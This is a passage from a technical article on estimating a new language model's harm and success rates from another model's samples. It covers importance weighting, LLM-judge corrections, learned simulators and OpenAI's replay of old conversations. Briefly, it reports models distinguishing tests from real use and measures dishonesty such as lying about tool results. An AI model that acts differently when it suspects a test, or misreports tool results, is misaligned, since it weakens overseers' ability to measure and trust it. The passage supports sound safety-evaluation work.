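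estimate = [ w(x₁) f(x₁) + … + w(x_N) f(x_N) ] / N

This estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals the target's value on average over repeated samples. The proxy writes x with probability q(x), so the average of a single term is

sum over x of q(x) × [ p(x) / q(x) ] × f(x) = sum over x of p(x) f(x) = target's value

The cancellation works only for rollouts that the proxy can produce. The exact overlap condition is that q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x) f(x) is not zero (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). If the target gives some harmful replies that the proxy can never give, the estimated harm rate is too low by the target's probability of giving those replies.

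For a language model, the weight of a whole rollout is a product over its tokens:

w(x) = [ p(a₁ | h₁) / q(a₁ | h₁) ] × … × [ p(a_T | h_T) / q(a_T | h_T) ]

Here a_t is the token at position t and h_t is the prefix before it. The probabilities of replies from tools and users cancel out of the product, as long as the replies depend only on the text so far and not on which model wrote it. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know those probabilities.

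### Why the success rate is easy to estimate and the failure rate is hard

In the running example, the target gets each step right with probability 0.80 and the proxy with probability 0.95. A correct step has a weight of 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842, and a wrong one has a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. A rollout with three correct steps has a weight of 0.842³ = 0.597. The proxy produces such a rollout 85.7% of the time, and every other rollout has an outcome of 0. The estimate therefore averages 0.597 × 0.857 = 0.512, which is the target's value.

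The mean squared weight is a common measure of how unevenly the weights are spread, and it is 1 for identical models. For one step it is 0.95 × 0.842² + 0.05 × 4² = 1.474. If both models continue after a mistake and each keeps the same success rate per step, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.474 with each step, reaching 3.2 over three steps and about 2,300 over twenty. The table shows where the large weights come from in the twenty-step task.

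| Mistakes in the rollout | Share of the proxy's rollouts | Share of the target's rollouts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 1.2% | 0.032 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 5.8% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 13.7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 20.5% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 21.8% | 16 |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 37.0% | 78 or more |

The average weight is 1, but 92% of the proxy's rollouts have a weight below 1. A few very large weights make up the difference. Rollouts with four or more mistakes are 1.6% of the proxy's rollouts but carry 59% of the total weight. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency toward low weights in language models, where the weight usually shrinks as the text gets longer because most sampled tokens have a ratio below 1.

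The estimate of the success rate is very precise despite these figures. Every successful rollout has the same small weight, 0.032, and the huge weights all fall on failures, which add nothing to the estimate because their outcome is 0. With 1,000 proxy rollouts, the standard error is 0.0005 for a success rate of 0.0115. With 1,000 rollouts from the target itself, it would be 0.0034, because the target would succeed only about 12 times, compared with about 358 for the proxy.

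If the evaluator instead adds up the weights of the failures to estimate the failure rate, the huge weights count in full. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is then 1.5, even though the rate cannot exceed 1. In this case the evaluator can easily avoid the problem by estimating the success rate and subtracting it from 1.

The precision of the estimate depends on the variance of weight times outcome, not the variance of the weights. To estimate a harm rate, an evaluator should look for a proxy that does the harm more often than the target. A proxy safer than the target will rarely produce a harmful rollout, and each one it does produce will have a very large weight.

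### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of direct samples from the target that would give the same variance as the weighted samples. Computing it exactly requires variances that the evaluator doesn't know, so most people use an approximation based on the weights alone:

effective sample size ≈ (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For a large sample this approaches N divided by the mean squared weight. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace how this approximation came about and argue that its assumptions are too unrealistic for it to be reliable. The approximation's main fault is that it ignores the outcome, so it gives the same value whatever the evaluator wants to estimate.

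| What 1,000 proxy rollouts are worth | 3 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| N / mean squared weight | 312 | 0.43 |
| True value when estimating the success rate | 5,700 | 48,000 |
| True value when adding up the weights of failures | 94 | 0.005 |

The approximation can also be far too optimistic. Suppose the target gives a certain harmful reply 1% of the time, the proxy gives it once in a million times, and the two models are otherwise alike. A sample of 1,000 proxy rollouts will almost certainly not contain the reply. Every weight is then about 0.99, the approximate effective sample size is 1,000, which is the maximum, and the estimated harm rate is zero. A high effective sample size is therefore not evidence that the two models' distributions overlap, although a low one is still a useful warning that the weights are uneven.

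### Per-decision, self-normalised and clipped weights

Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the steps up to that reward. Later steps cannot change that reward, so their ratios add only noise. To estimate the failure rate in the twenty-step task, the evaluator can count a failure at the first mistake and ignore the ratios after it. With 1,000 rollouts, this lowers the standard error from 1.5 to 0.04 and keeps the estimate unbiased. The same approach suits a long conversation in which the harmful reply comes early.

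When rewards arrive at several steps, per-decision weighting can make the estimate worse. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step task where it raises the variance from 0.12 to 0.24. This happens because errors at different steps may cancel when the steps share a weight. For example, if every rollout gains one point at the first step and loses it at the second, the total is always zero, and so is the ordinary weighted estimate. Per-decision weighting multiplies the gain and the loss by different numbers, so they no longer cancel and the estimate varies randomly. But if the evaluator counts an event only once, when it first happens, per-decision weighting never raises the variance.

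Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so does the estimate, and the estimated success and failure rates add up to 1. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The method also requires overlap for all of the target's behaviour, including rollouts whose outcome is 0, because they contribute to the sum of the weights.

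Clipping, also called winsorising, replaces any weighted outcome above a limit M with M. Orenstein (2018), in *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization*, proves that this never raises the variance. But it adds bias, and when the outcome is whether a harm happens, the clipped estimate of the harm's rate is too low on average. To choose the limit, Orenstein computes the estimate at several limits and picks the lowest limit at and above which all the estimates agree to within sampling error.

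These forms can be compared on a sample of 1,000 proxy rollouts of the twenty-step task in which each number of mistakes is about as frequent as expected, two rollouts have five mistakes, and none has more. The weights add up to 781 instead of 1,000, and the approximate effective sample size is 37.

| Estimator | Success rate (true value 0.0115) | Failure rate (true value 0.988) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 0.0115 | 0.770 |
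| Self-normalised | 0.0148 | 0.985 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.0115 | 0.552 |

Self-normalising corrects the failure rate but makes the success rate 28% too high, because the missing large weights now affect an estimate that didn't depend on them before. The ordinary form is usually better for rare harms with a well-chosen proxy, for the same reason. Owen shows that the ordinary estimate could in theory have zero variance, while the self-normalised one cannot, however good the proxy.

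An evaluator who can sample from the target can also use a defensive mixture, in which some of the rollouts come from the target. If a fraction α come from the target, and the evaluator divides the target's probability for each text by the mixture's probability instead of the proxy's, no weight can exceed 1/α. With a tenth of the rollouts from the target, the largest possible weight is 10, even for a very long text. For a rare event, the variance is then at most about ten times that of direct sampling.

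### The curse of horizon

The variance of a product of ratios can grow exponentially with the number of steps, a problem that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. They point out that self-normalising often reduces the variance but in general doesn't remove this growth.

One remedy is to weight each situation by the ratio of how often the two policies reach it, regardless of the path taken. Suppose two agents walk around a ring of positions, one mostly clockwise and the other mostly anticlockwise. Their paths increasingly differ, but in the long run both visit every position equally often. Estimating the average reward per step then requires only the ratio of their probabilities for the current action. This remedy rarely helps with language models. A language model's situation is the whole prefix, and only one path leads to each prefix,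 so the ratio of how often two models reach it is still the product of the ratios for every token.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed is roughly exp(D). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight over the target's rollouts. D adds up over the steps of a rollout, so the required number of samples grows exponentially with length. If D is 0.01 per token, a text of 4,096 tokens needs about e⁴¹, or 6 × 10¹⁷, rollouts.

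The rule gives a rough order of magnitude, and it is better at identifying samples that are too small than at showing that a sample is large enough. In the twenty-step task, D is 2.8, which suggests about 16 rollouts, but estimates of the failure rate were still poor with 1,000. Owen calculates that the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only with 6.55 × 10¹² times exp(D) samples. But with far fewer than exp(D) samples, a bad estimate is very likely.

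The rule above is for outcomes in general. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the version for a single event, in which D compares the proxy with only the target rollouts where the event happens. In the twenty-step task, this gives about 3 rollouts for success and 18 for failure. The figure for success is 1 / 0.358, the average number of proxy rollouts needed to get one success.

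### Weights between two copies of the same model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often find that the weights are not close to 1, even when both models have the same parameters. This happens because they generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute the training updates with another, and the two programs round numbers differently.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence written by Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the generating program produced "that", while the training program's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the two programs' log-probabilities differed little on average, but they differed by nearly 1 for extreme tokens, a probability ratio of almost 2.7.

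The mismatch can be much worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured such a model after training and found a mean squared weight of more than 22 for a single token, compared with 1.474 for a whole step in the running example. Rare, sharp disagreements cause nearly all of that value. They therefore clip the weights, with a tighter limit for tokens that the model is confident about, and this gave the best average results on all three models they trained.

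Small parameter updates can also make weighting fail. In Li, Zhou and Lan's experiments with a model and its older copy, weighting kept the training of Qwen3-1.7B close to normal until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the number of samples. Training updates can amplify small errors, so an evaluation might not fail as soon. But these results make it unlikely that weights over long texts would stay manageable between models from different developers.

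### Estimating rare harms with an altered version of the target

Evaluators can choose the proxy model specifically to measure a rare harm. Owen shows that with direct sampling, the number of rollouts needed for a standard error of 10% of the harm's rate is about 100 divided by that rate, or a million rollouts for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 replies.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first checked whether such rare harms exist. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safety training. A separate model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table compares a single reply, generated by always picking the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

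| Target | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues then estimated the harm rate for each request from a proxy's replies. The best possible proxy would write only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target does. Weight times outcome would then be the same for every reply, so the estimate would have zero variance. Nobody can build this proxy without already knowing the harm rate, so they approximated it with a version of the target altered to give harmful replies more often.

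An altered model that strays too far from the target produces samples with very uneven importance weights, so the study used two methods to keep it close. One mixes the target's token probabilities into the altered model's at every step, which limits the ratio for each token. The other has the altered model write only the opening of the reply and the target write the rest. After the switch, every ratio is 1 because both probabilities are the same, so the weight depends only on the opening, however long the reply is. The strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point were chosen using a tenth of the requests.

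With 1,000 weighted replies per request, most estimates agreed with the rates from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in two of the models. There, it reduced the number of samples needed more for flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

The comparison leaves out every request for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, this excludes 82% of requests. The evidence for the method's accuracy therefore covers rates only down to about 1 in 10,000, and even there the direct estimates are noisy. For example, ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with any rate from 0.05% to 0.18%.

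For some requests the weighted estimate was zero or extremely small, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Such a number may be correct, but the same result would appear if the altered model never wrote the kind of harmful reply that the target gives. The judge's mistakes can also hide a low harm rate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and the true harm rate is 1 in 100,000, false alarms will outnumber harmful replies by about 100 to 1.

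A harm rate also applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites with high estimates were more dangerous. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites with the highest estimates.

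They used the estimates for many wordings to predict the worst case among n new ones:

chance that at least one new request has a harm rate above t = 1 − (share of tested requests at or below t)ⁿ

If 1% of the tested requests exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The predictions were accurate on 70% of the rewritten requests, which were held out. But the rewrites were split at random, so versions of the same request probably fell on both sides of the split. Real users may also ask quite different things.

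### When the inputs are random instead of the replies

Importance weighting can also be applied to a model's inputs. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies models that always choose the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes the model produce a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The computing budget allows only about 65,000 runs, so direct sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

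ARC's weighted methods favour inputs that make the chosen token more likely, and weight each input by its original probability divided by its probability under the new sampling. ARC compared them with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the token. The weighted methods were more accurate on models with one, two and four layers.

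Activation extrapolation has an advantage when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. ARC's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that finding an input for a given output is infeasible. No search would produce a useful sample, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the probability of a given output. The experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs with independent tokens, which is far from an agent carrying out a harmful plan.

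### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also starts from the target and an altered version in which the harm is common, but it uses no importance weights. Before sampling each token, it blends the two models' scores for every possible next token, in a proportion the evaluator can vary from all altered model to all target. The evaluator measures the harm rate at blends where the harm is still common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extends the line to the target.

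For example, suppose the harm rate is 10% when the target's share of the blend is 0.4, and 1% when it is 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for each increase of 0.2, so the line predicts 0.01% for the target alone. In a test with Qwen3-4B, this approach needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling to separate requests the model sometimes complied with from those it never complied with in 100,000 attempts. It also did better than importance weighting. The test measured how well the method sorted requests, but not how accurate its estimated rates were.

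Importance weighting is unbiased under overlap, but a few huge weights can make the estimate unreliable. Path extrapolation uses no weights, but it assumes that the line stays straight all the way to the target, a pattern that has been observed but not proved.

A serious objection is that the altered model may express the harmful behaviour in different words from the target. Suppose the target gives dangerous instructions as a plain list once in a million replies and inside a story once in 100,000, while the altered model nearly always writes the list. As the altered model's share of the blend grows, lists become common but stories stay rare. Extending the line back to the target alone then gives a rate of about one in a million, when the true rate is 11 times that. More rollouts at the same blends would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

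Importance weighting has the same weakness at any realistic sample size, because the altered model writes no stories for the evaluator to weight. With enough rollouts the estimate would become accurate, provided that the altered model can write a story at all. A defensive mixture would also help, but only with about 100,000 rollouts from the target, which is roughly how many it takes to get a story.

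### What the evaluator must be able to read

Importance weighting requires the probability of every sampled token under both models. Computing the target's probabilities is faster than sampling from it, because the target can process a finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token. Path extrapolation requires both models' scores for every possible next token at each step, not just the sampled one, and is simplest when the two models share a vocabulary.

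The probabilities must also match how each model chooses its tokens. Li, Zhou and Lan list several ways this can fail. For example, a program may report probabilities from before it discards unlikely tokens, or converting text back into tokens may produce a different sequence from the one the model wrote. The evaluator should therefore save the token sequence and its probabilities during sampling, and compute the target's probabilities with the settings its users will have.

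Angell and colleagues also needed the target's parameters to build the altered version. Doubly robust estimates add predicted outcomes to reduce the variance, but they still use importance weights. Those weights require token probabilities, which outsiders cannot get for many closed models.

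## Correcting the estimate without the models' probabilities

An evaluator who can't read token probabilities can use predicted outcomes instead. In a typical case, people have labelled replies from an older model, the proxy, as good or bad, and the evaluator wants to know how often replies from a new model, the target, are good. Having people label the target's replies costs much more than sampling them, so a judge, usually another language model, scores both models' replies.

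### Three ways to use a judge

Let f(x) be the human label for reply x (1 for good, 0 for bad), and let g(x) be the judge's score. The judge's error is f(x) − g(x), which is negative when the judge's score is too high.

direct method = average of g over the target's replies

prediction-powered inference = direct method + average of (f − g) over the proxy's labelled replies

doubly robust estimate = direct method + average of w × (f − g) over the proxy's labelled replies

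Here w is the reply's importance weight. The following conditions assume that the judge is fixed before anyone looks at the labels. The direct method is unbiased exactly when the judge's errors on the target's replies average zero. Prediction-powered inference is unbiased exactly when the judge's average error is the same on both models' replies. The doubly robust estimate is so named because it is unbiased if either the judge makes no errors, or the weights are exact and overlap holds.

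Weighting the errors instead of the labels usually reduces the noise, because large weights then multiply small numbers. But it doesn't solve the problem of long texts. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that when nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the correction almost disappears and the doubly robust estimate keeps the direct method's bias.

Prediction-powered inference needs no importance weights, but its usual justification assumes that one model wrote all the replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased under that assumption, for any number of labels. The proof doesn't apply when an older model wrote the labelled replies.

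### A correction that makes the estimate worse

Suppose a judge approves 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them, and that 50% of the old model's replies and 80% of the new model's are good.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 50% | 80% |
| Replies the judge approves | 62.5% | 82% |
| Judge's average error | −12.5 points | −2 points |
| Good replies among the approved ones | 76% | 93% |

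The direct method gives 82%, which is 2 points too high. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 12.5 points measured on the old model and gives 69.5%, which is 10.5 points too low. The judge is equally accurate on both models, but it mainly overrates bad replies, and the new model writes fewer of them.

Exact importance weights would fix this. They average 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 over the old model's good replies and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 over its bad ones. The weighted average error is then 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.30 = −0.02, and the doubly robust estimate is 80%.

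In this case there is also a solution without weights. If the judge's approval rates for good and bad replies are the same for both models, the evaluator can measure them on the old model and calculate

share of good replies = (approval rate − approval rate for bad replies) / (approval rate for good replies − approval rate for bad replies)

which gives (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that fixed approval rates are a realistic assumption when the evaluator uses the same judge and prompt throughout. Methods that instead assume an approval always means the same thing are sensitive to the change of model. In the table, an approved reply is good 76% of the time for one model and 93% for the other.

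*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explicitly relies on the same assumption to compare two models. The assumption can fail because judges have biases. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) lists several from earlier research, including biases related to reply length and a preference for the judge's own writing. If the new model's bad replies are longer and the judge approves 50% of them instead of 30%, the judge's overall approval rate rises to 86%, and the formula also gives 86% instead of 80%.

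### OTROPE: matching replies by similarity

OTROPE keeps the form of the doubly robust estimate but replaces the probability ratios with weights based on how similar the replies are:

1. People label the older model's replies. The new model answers prompts of the same kind, and nobody labels its replies.
2. A judge scores every reply from both models.
3. An embedding model turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.
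4. Optimal transport, described earlier for recalibrating scores, gives each labelled reply a weight. The weights add up to 1 and minimise the total distance needed to move the weighted labelled replies onto the new model's replies.
5. The estimate is the direct method plus the weighted sum of the judge's errors on the labelled replies.

In step 4, a labelled reply can receive any amount of weight, so the optimal plan matches every new reply to the nearest labelled one. A labelled reply that is nearest to 3% of the new replies gets a weight of 3%. OTROPE therefore corrects the judge's score for each new reply by the judge's error on the most similar labelled reply. The software blurs this matching slightly to make it easier to compute.

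In the example above, this works if the embedding places good replies nearest to other good replies and bad replies nearest to other bad ones. The good labelled replies then get 80% of the weight, and the estimate is correct. If the embedding doesn't separate good replies from bad ones, each group keeps half of the weight, and OTROPE gives the same 69.5% as prediction-powered inference.

Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as both samples grow, under two main conditions. Labelled replies must exist near every kind of reply the new model gives, and the judge's error must change only gradually across embeddings. The guarantee is weak for realistic samples because one part of the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is the effective dimension of the embeddings. They measured d at 24 to 29. With d = 24, halving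 that part of the bound requires 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many labels.

### Tests on simulated and real replies

In the simulations, prompts and replies are lists of numbers, and the new model's replies differ from the old model's by a chosen shift. For a given prompt, each unit of shift is two standard deviations. The table gives the mean absolute error over 200 repeats with 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled replies.

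| Shift | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered inference | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 2.03 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 6.42 | 4.01 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 8.23 | 5.99 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 11.45 | 9.46 | 6.21 |

OTROPE had the smallest error at every shift. But apart from random noise, the judge's error in this simulation depends on only two quantities, and the embedding consists of those two, so replies with similar embeddings are guaranteed to have similar judge errors. OTROPE's advantage still shrinks as the shift grows, because fewer labelled replies resemble the new ones. Its error is 88% lower than that of prediction-powered inference at a shift of 1 and 34% lower at a shift of 5.

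Prediction-powered inference did slightly better than OTROPE when the spread of the replies changed but their average did not. In that case, prediction-powered inference's assumption of equal average errors holds, so there is nothing for reweighting to correct.

The real data came from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, two collections of model replies with human preferences. The goal was to estimate how often people preferred the target's reply to an opponent's. Five open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters served as judges, and a small network trained on the labelled data combined their verdicts. Because token probabilities were unavailable, the doubly robust estimate used weights from a classifier trained to tell the two models' replies apart. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

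| Target | Source of the labelled replies | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered inference | OTROPE | DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Koala-13B | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Koala-13B | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 22.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three Llama and Qwen models | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | Three Llama and Qwen models | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 16.4 |

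OTROPE was the most accurate for all four targets. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, a judge with 671 billion parameters, is less informative, because that judge got no correction from human labels. OTROPE seems to need both the small judges and the reweighted human labels. For the mixed target in the last row, the judges alone were off by 25.6 points and the reweighted labels alone by 25.8.

The ten repeats for each target reused nearly the same data, so the evidence amounts to little more than four comparisons of the methods, one per target. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each repeat drew 1,400 labelled comparisons from a pool of 1,408. OTROPE's error still had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across these repeats, so its estimate is unstable for this target, and its 2.2-point lead over the doubly robust estimate is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

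### Do similar replies have similar judge errors?

Xiang and colleagues checked whether labelled replies lie close to the target's replies, but not whether the judge makes similar errors on both. On Chatbot Arena, the target's replies were about as close to the nearest labelled reply as to one another. On RewardBench 2, they were almost six times as far away, which fits OTROPE's larger errors there.

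The results also depend on how the embedding represents the text. Reducing each embedding from the 128 numbers used in the main tests to 64 raised the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 1.0 to 7.6 points, barely better than the 8.0 points for prediction-powered inference. Replacing the neural embedding with simple word counts worked about as well or better in three of four set-ups, but raised the error from 2.9 to 11.4 points in the fourth. These choices should matter less if similarity reliably predicted judge errors.

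A more general reason for doubt is that two texts that differ only by a negation can have similar embeddings and very different consequences, as Liu and colleagues warn in their work on agents. For example, a judge might be right about "This dose is safe for children" and wrong about "This dose is not safe for children", and OTROPE would still treat them as near neighbours.

An evaluator can check part of the assumption using the existing labels, by predicting the judge's error on each labelled reply from its errors on the nearest other labelled replies. If this is no more accurate than using the overall average error, the embedding provides no useful information about where the judge goes wrong. A good result would still apply only to the old model. To check whether the judge makes the same errors on similar replies from the new model, the evaluator needs labels for some of those replies.

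### Simulating the environment from other agents' logs

OTROPE evaluates single replies, but an agent's actions also change what it sees next. A world model is trained on logs to predict how the environment responds. The target can then act in the simulated environment, and the average predicted score estimates its value. The target chooses its own actions, so the evaluator doesn't need the probabilities of the models that produced the logs.

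Liu and colleagues built such a simulator for language model agents. An encoder compresses each observation into 64 numbers, and an adapter translates these into inputs the target can read. After the target picks an action, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps to produce the next observation. Other parts of the network predict the reward and when the episode ends.

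They tested the method on HotpotQA (answering questions by searching), ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop. For WebShop and one of the two ALFWorld tests, the logs came from three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other versions from the same training series as the target. None of the logs came from the target.

Each target had five levels of ability, created by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. The table compares true and estimated scores at 0% and 100%.

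| Test | No random actions: true | Estimated | Only random actions: true | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, first version | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, later version | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

The estimates for the unaltered targets are three to seven times too high, and in the ALFWorld tests an agent that acts at random looks almost as good as the trained one. This is probably due in part to the training, which counts successful logs five times. For ALFWorld, the training also gives successes and failures equal total weight when the model learns to predict rewards, although fewer than 6% of the logged attempts succeeded.

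Liu and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to rank agents, and report rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.90 with the agents' true scores in these five tests. Ranking the agents by their share of random actions, which needs no simulator, would have done as well on HotpotQA and WebShop and better in the other three tests. A sixth test, which pooled two differently trained HotpotQA agents, gave a correlation of 0.81. This test is somewhat more informative, but most of the differences in ability there may also come from the random actions.

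The theory also has a problem. When the simulator generates an observation, it is guided towards those that make the target's later actions more probable. In reality, the next page depends on what has happened so far, not on what the agent will do afterwards. The proof that this guidance can reproduce the target's true behaviour omits the factor for the logging models' action probabilities.

For example, suppose a product is in stock half of the time. With one action left, both the logging model and the target click "buy" 90% of the time if it is in stock and take one other action the remaining 10%. If it is sold out, both choose evenly among ten actions. At full strength, the guidance weights "in stock" by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and "sold out" by 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, so the simulated product is in stock 89% of the time. This makes the guidance a poor basis for estimating success rates, but it may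 still help with ranking. In the experiments, removing it lowered the rank correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30.

The guidance also requires gradients through the target, and the adapter feeds directly into the target's input layer. An evaluator therefore needs the target's weights and can't use this version on closed models.

### A warning from robot simulators

Robotics researchers have compared learned simulators with more reliable tests. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot policies from the same 300 starting positions in a physics simulator and in two world models that generate video. The world models were their own PrimeSim and a public video model trained further on the same kind of task.

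| True success rate of the three strongest policies | Underestimate by the comparison model | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 12.0 points | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 18.3 points | 66.7% |

The comparison model ranks the best of the three policies last. Its rank correlation over all eight policies is still 0.90, because the weaker ones are easy to tell apart. Developers usually choose which version to release from among the strongest candidates, so a high overall correlation can hide the errors that affect their choice. The misranking may occur because generated video sometimes spoils an attempt that would have succeeded. This would lower the estimates for strong policies more, since they succeed more often.

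PrimeSim ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points and a maximum of 7.0, so the problem isn't inherent in learned simulators. But this study's reference was itself a simulator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Its video model ranked eight policies well but underestimated their success rates, the opposite of the error in the language agent tests.

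The Gemini Robotics Team also used the simulator to find failures, which can work even if its estimates of how often they happen are inaccurate. They searched for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes and recreated some of the scenes with real props to check the results. In one, a robot told to close a laptop closed it even though a pair of scissors was lying on it, both in the simulator and in reality.

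### What takes the place of the probabilities

Each method avoids token probabilities by assuming something about the judge or the environment:

| Method | Assumption that replaces the probabilities |
|---|---|
| Direct method | The judge's errors on the target's replies average zero |
| Prediction-powered inference with the proxy's labels | The judge's average error is the same on both models' replies |
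| Correction by approval rates | The judge approves good replies equally often for both models, and likewise bad ones |
| Doubly robust estimate with a classifier | The classifier recovers the true probability ratios, or the judge makes no errors |
| OTROPE | Labelled replies resemble the target's, and the judge makes similar errors on similar replies |
| World model | The simulated environment responds to the target's actions as the real one would |

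The proxy's data alone can't confirm any of these assumptions for the target. If the evaluator can get even a few labels for the target's own replies, prediction-powered inference is unbiased without these assumptions. In the earlier example, 100 such labels and a large number of judge scores give a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 points for the 100 labels alone. With labels only from the old model, no matter how many, the estimate stays 10.5 points too low. The same approach works for a simulator, with real runs of the target in place of the labels.

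## Replaying one model's conversations with another

An unreleased model has no real conversations, so OpenAI's deployment simulation replays those of a model already in use. The old model (the proxy) supplies the conversation prefixes, and the new model (the target) writes the next reply.

### The five steps

Williams and colleagues call the new model X and the old one Y:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
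2. Have X write the next reply, using software and tools as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions and have a language model grade every reply. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of X's real rate.
5. After the release, grade X's real conversations with the same instructions and compare the rates.

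They write X → Y for X's replies to prefixes from Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations.

Replays look much less like tests than most evaluations do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. However, GPT-5.2 was replying to its own old conversations in these replays, so the comparison doesn't show whether a new model would notice that a different model wrote its earlier replies.

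### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out conversations that had attached files or came from business customers or users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

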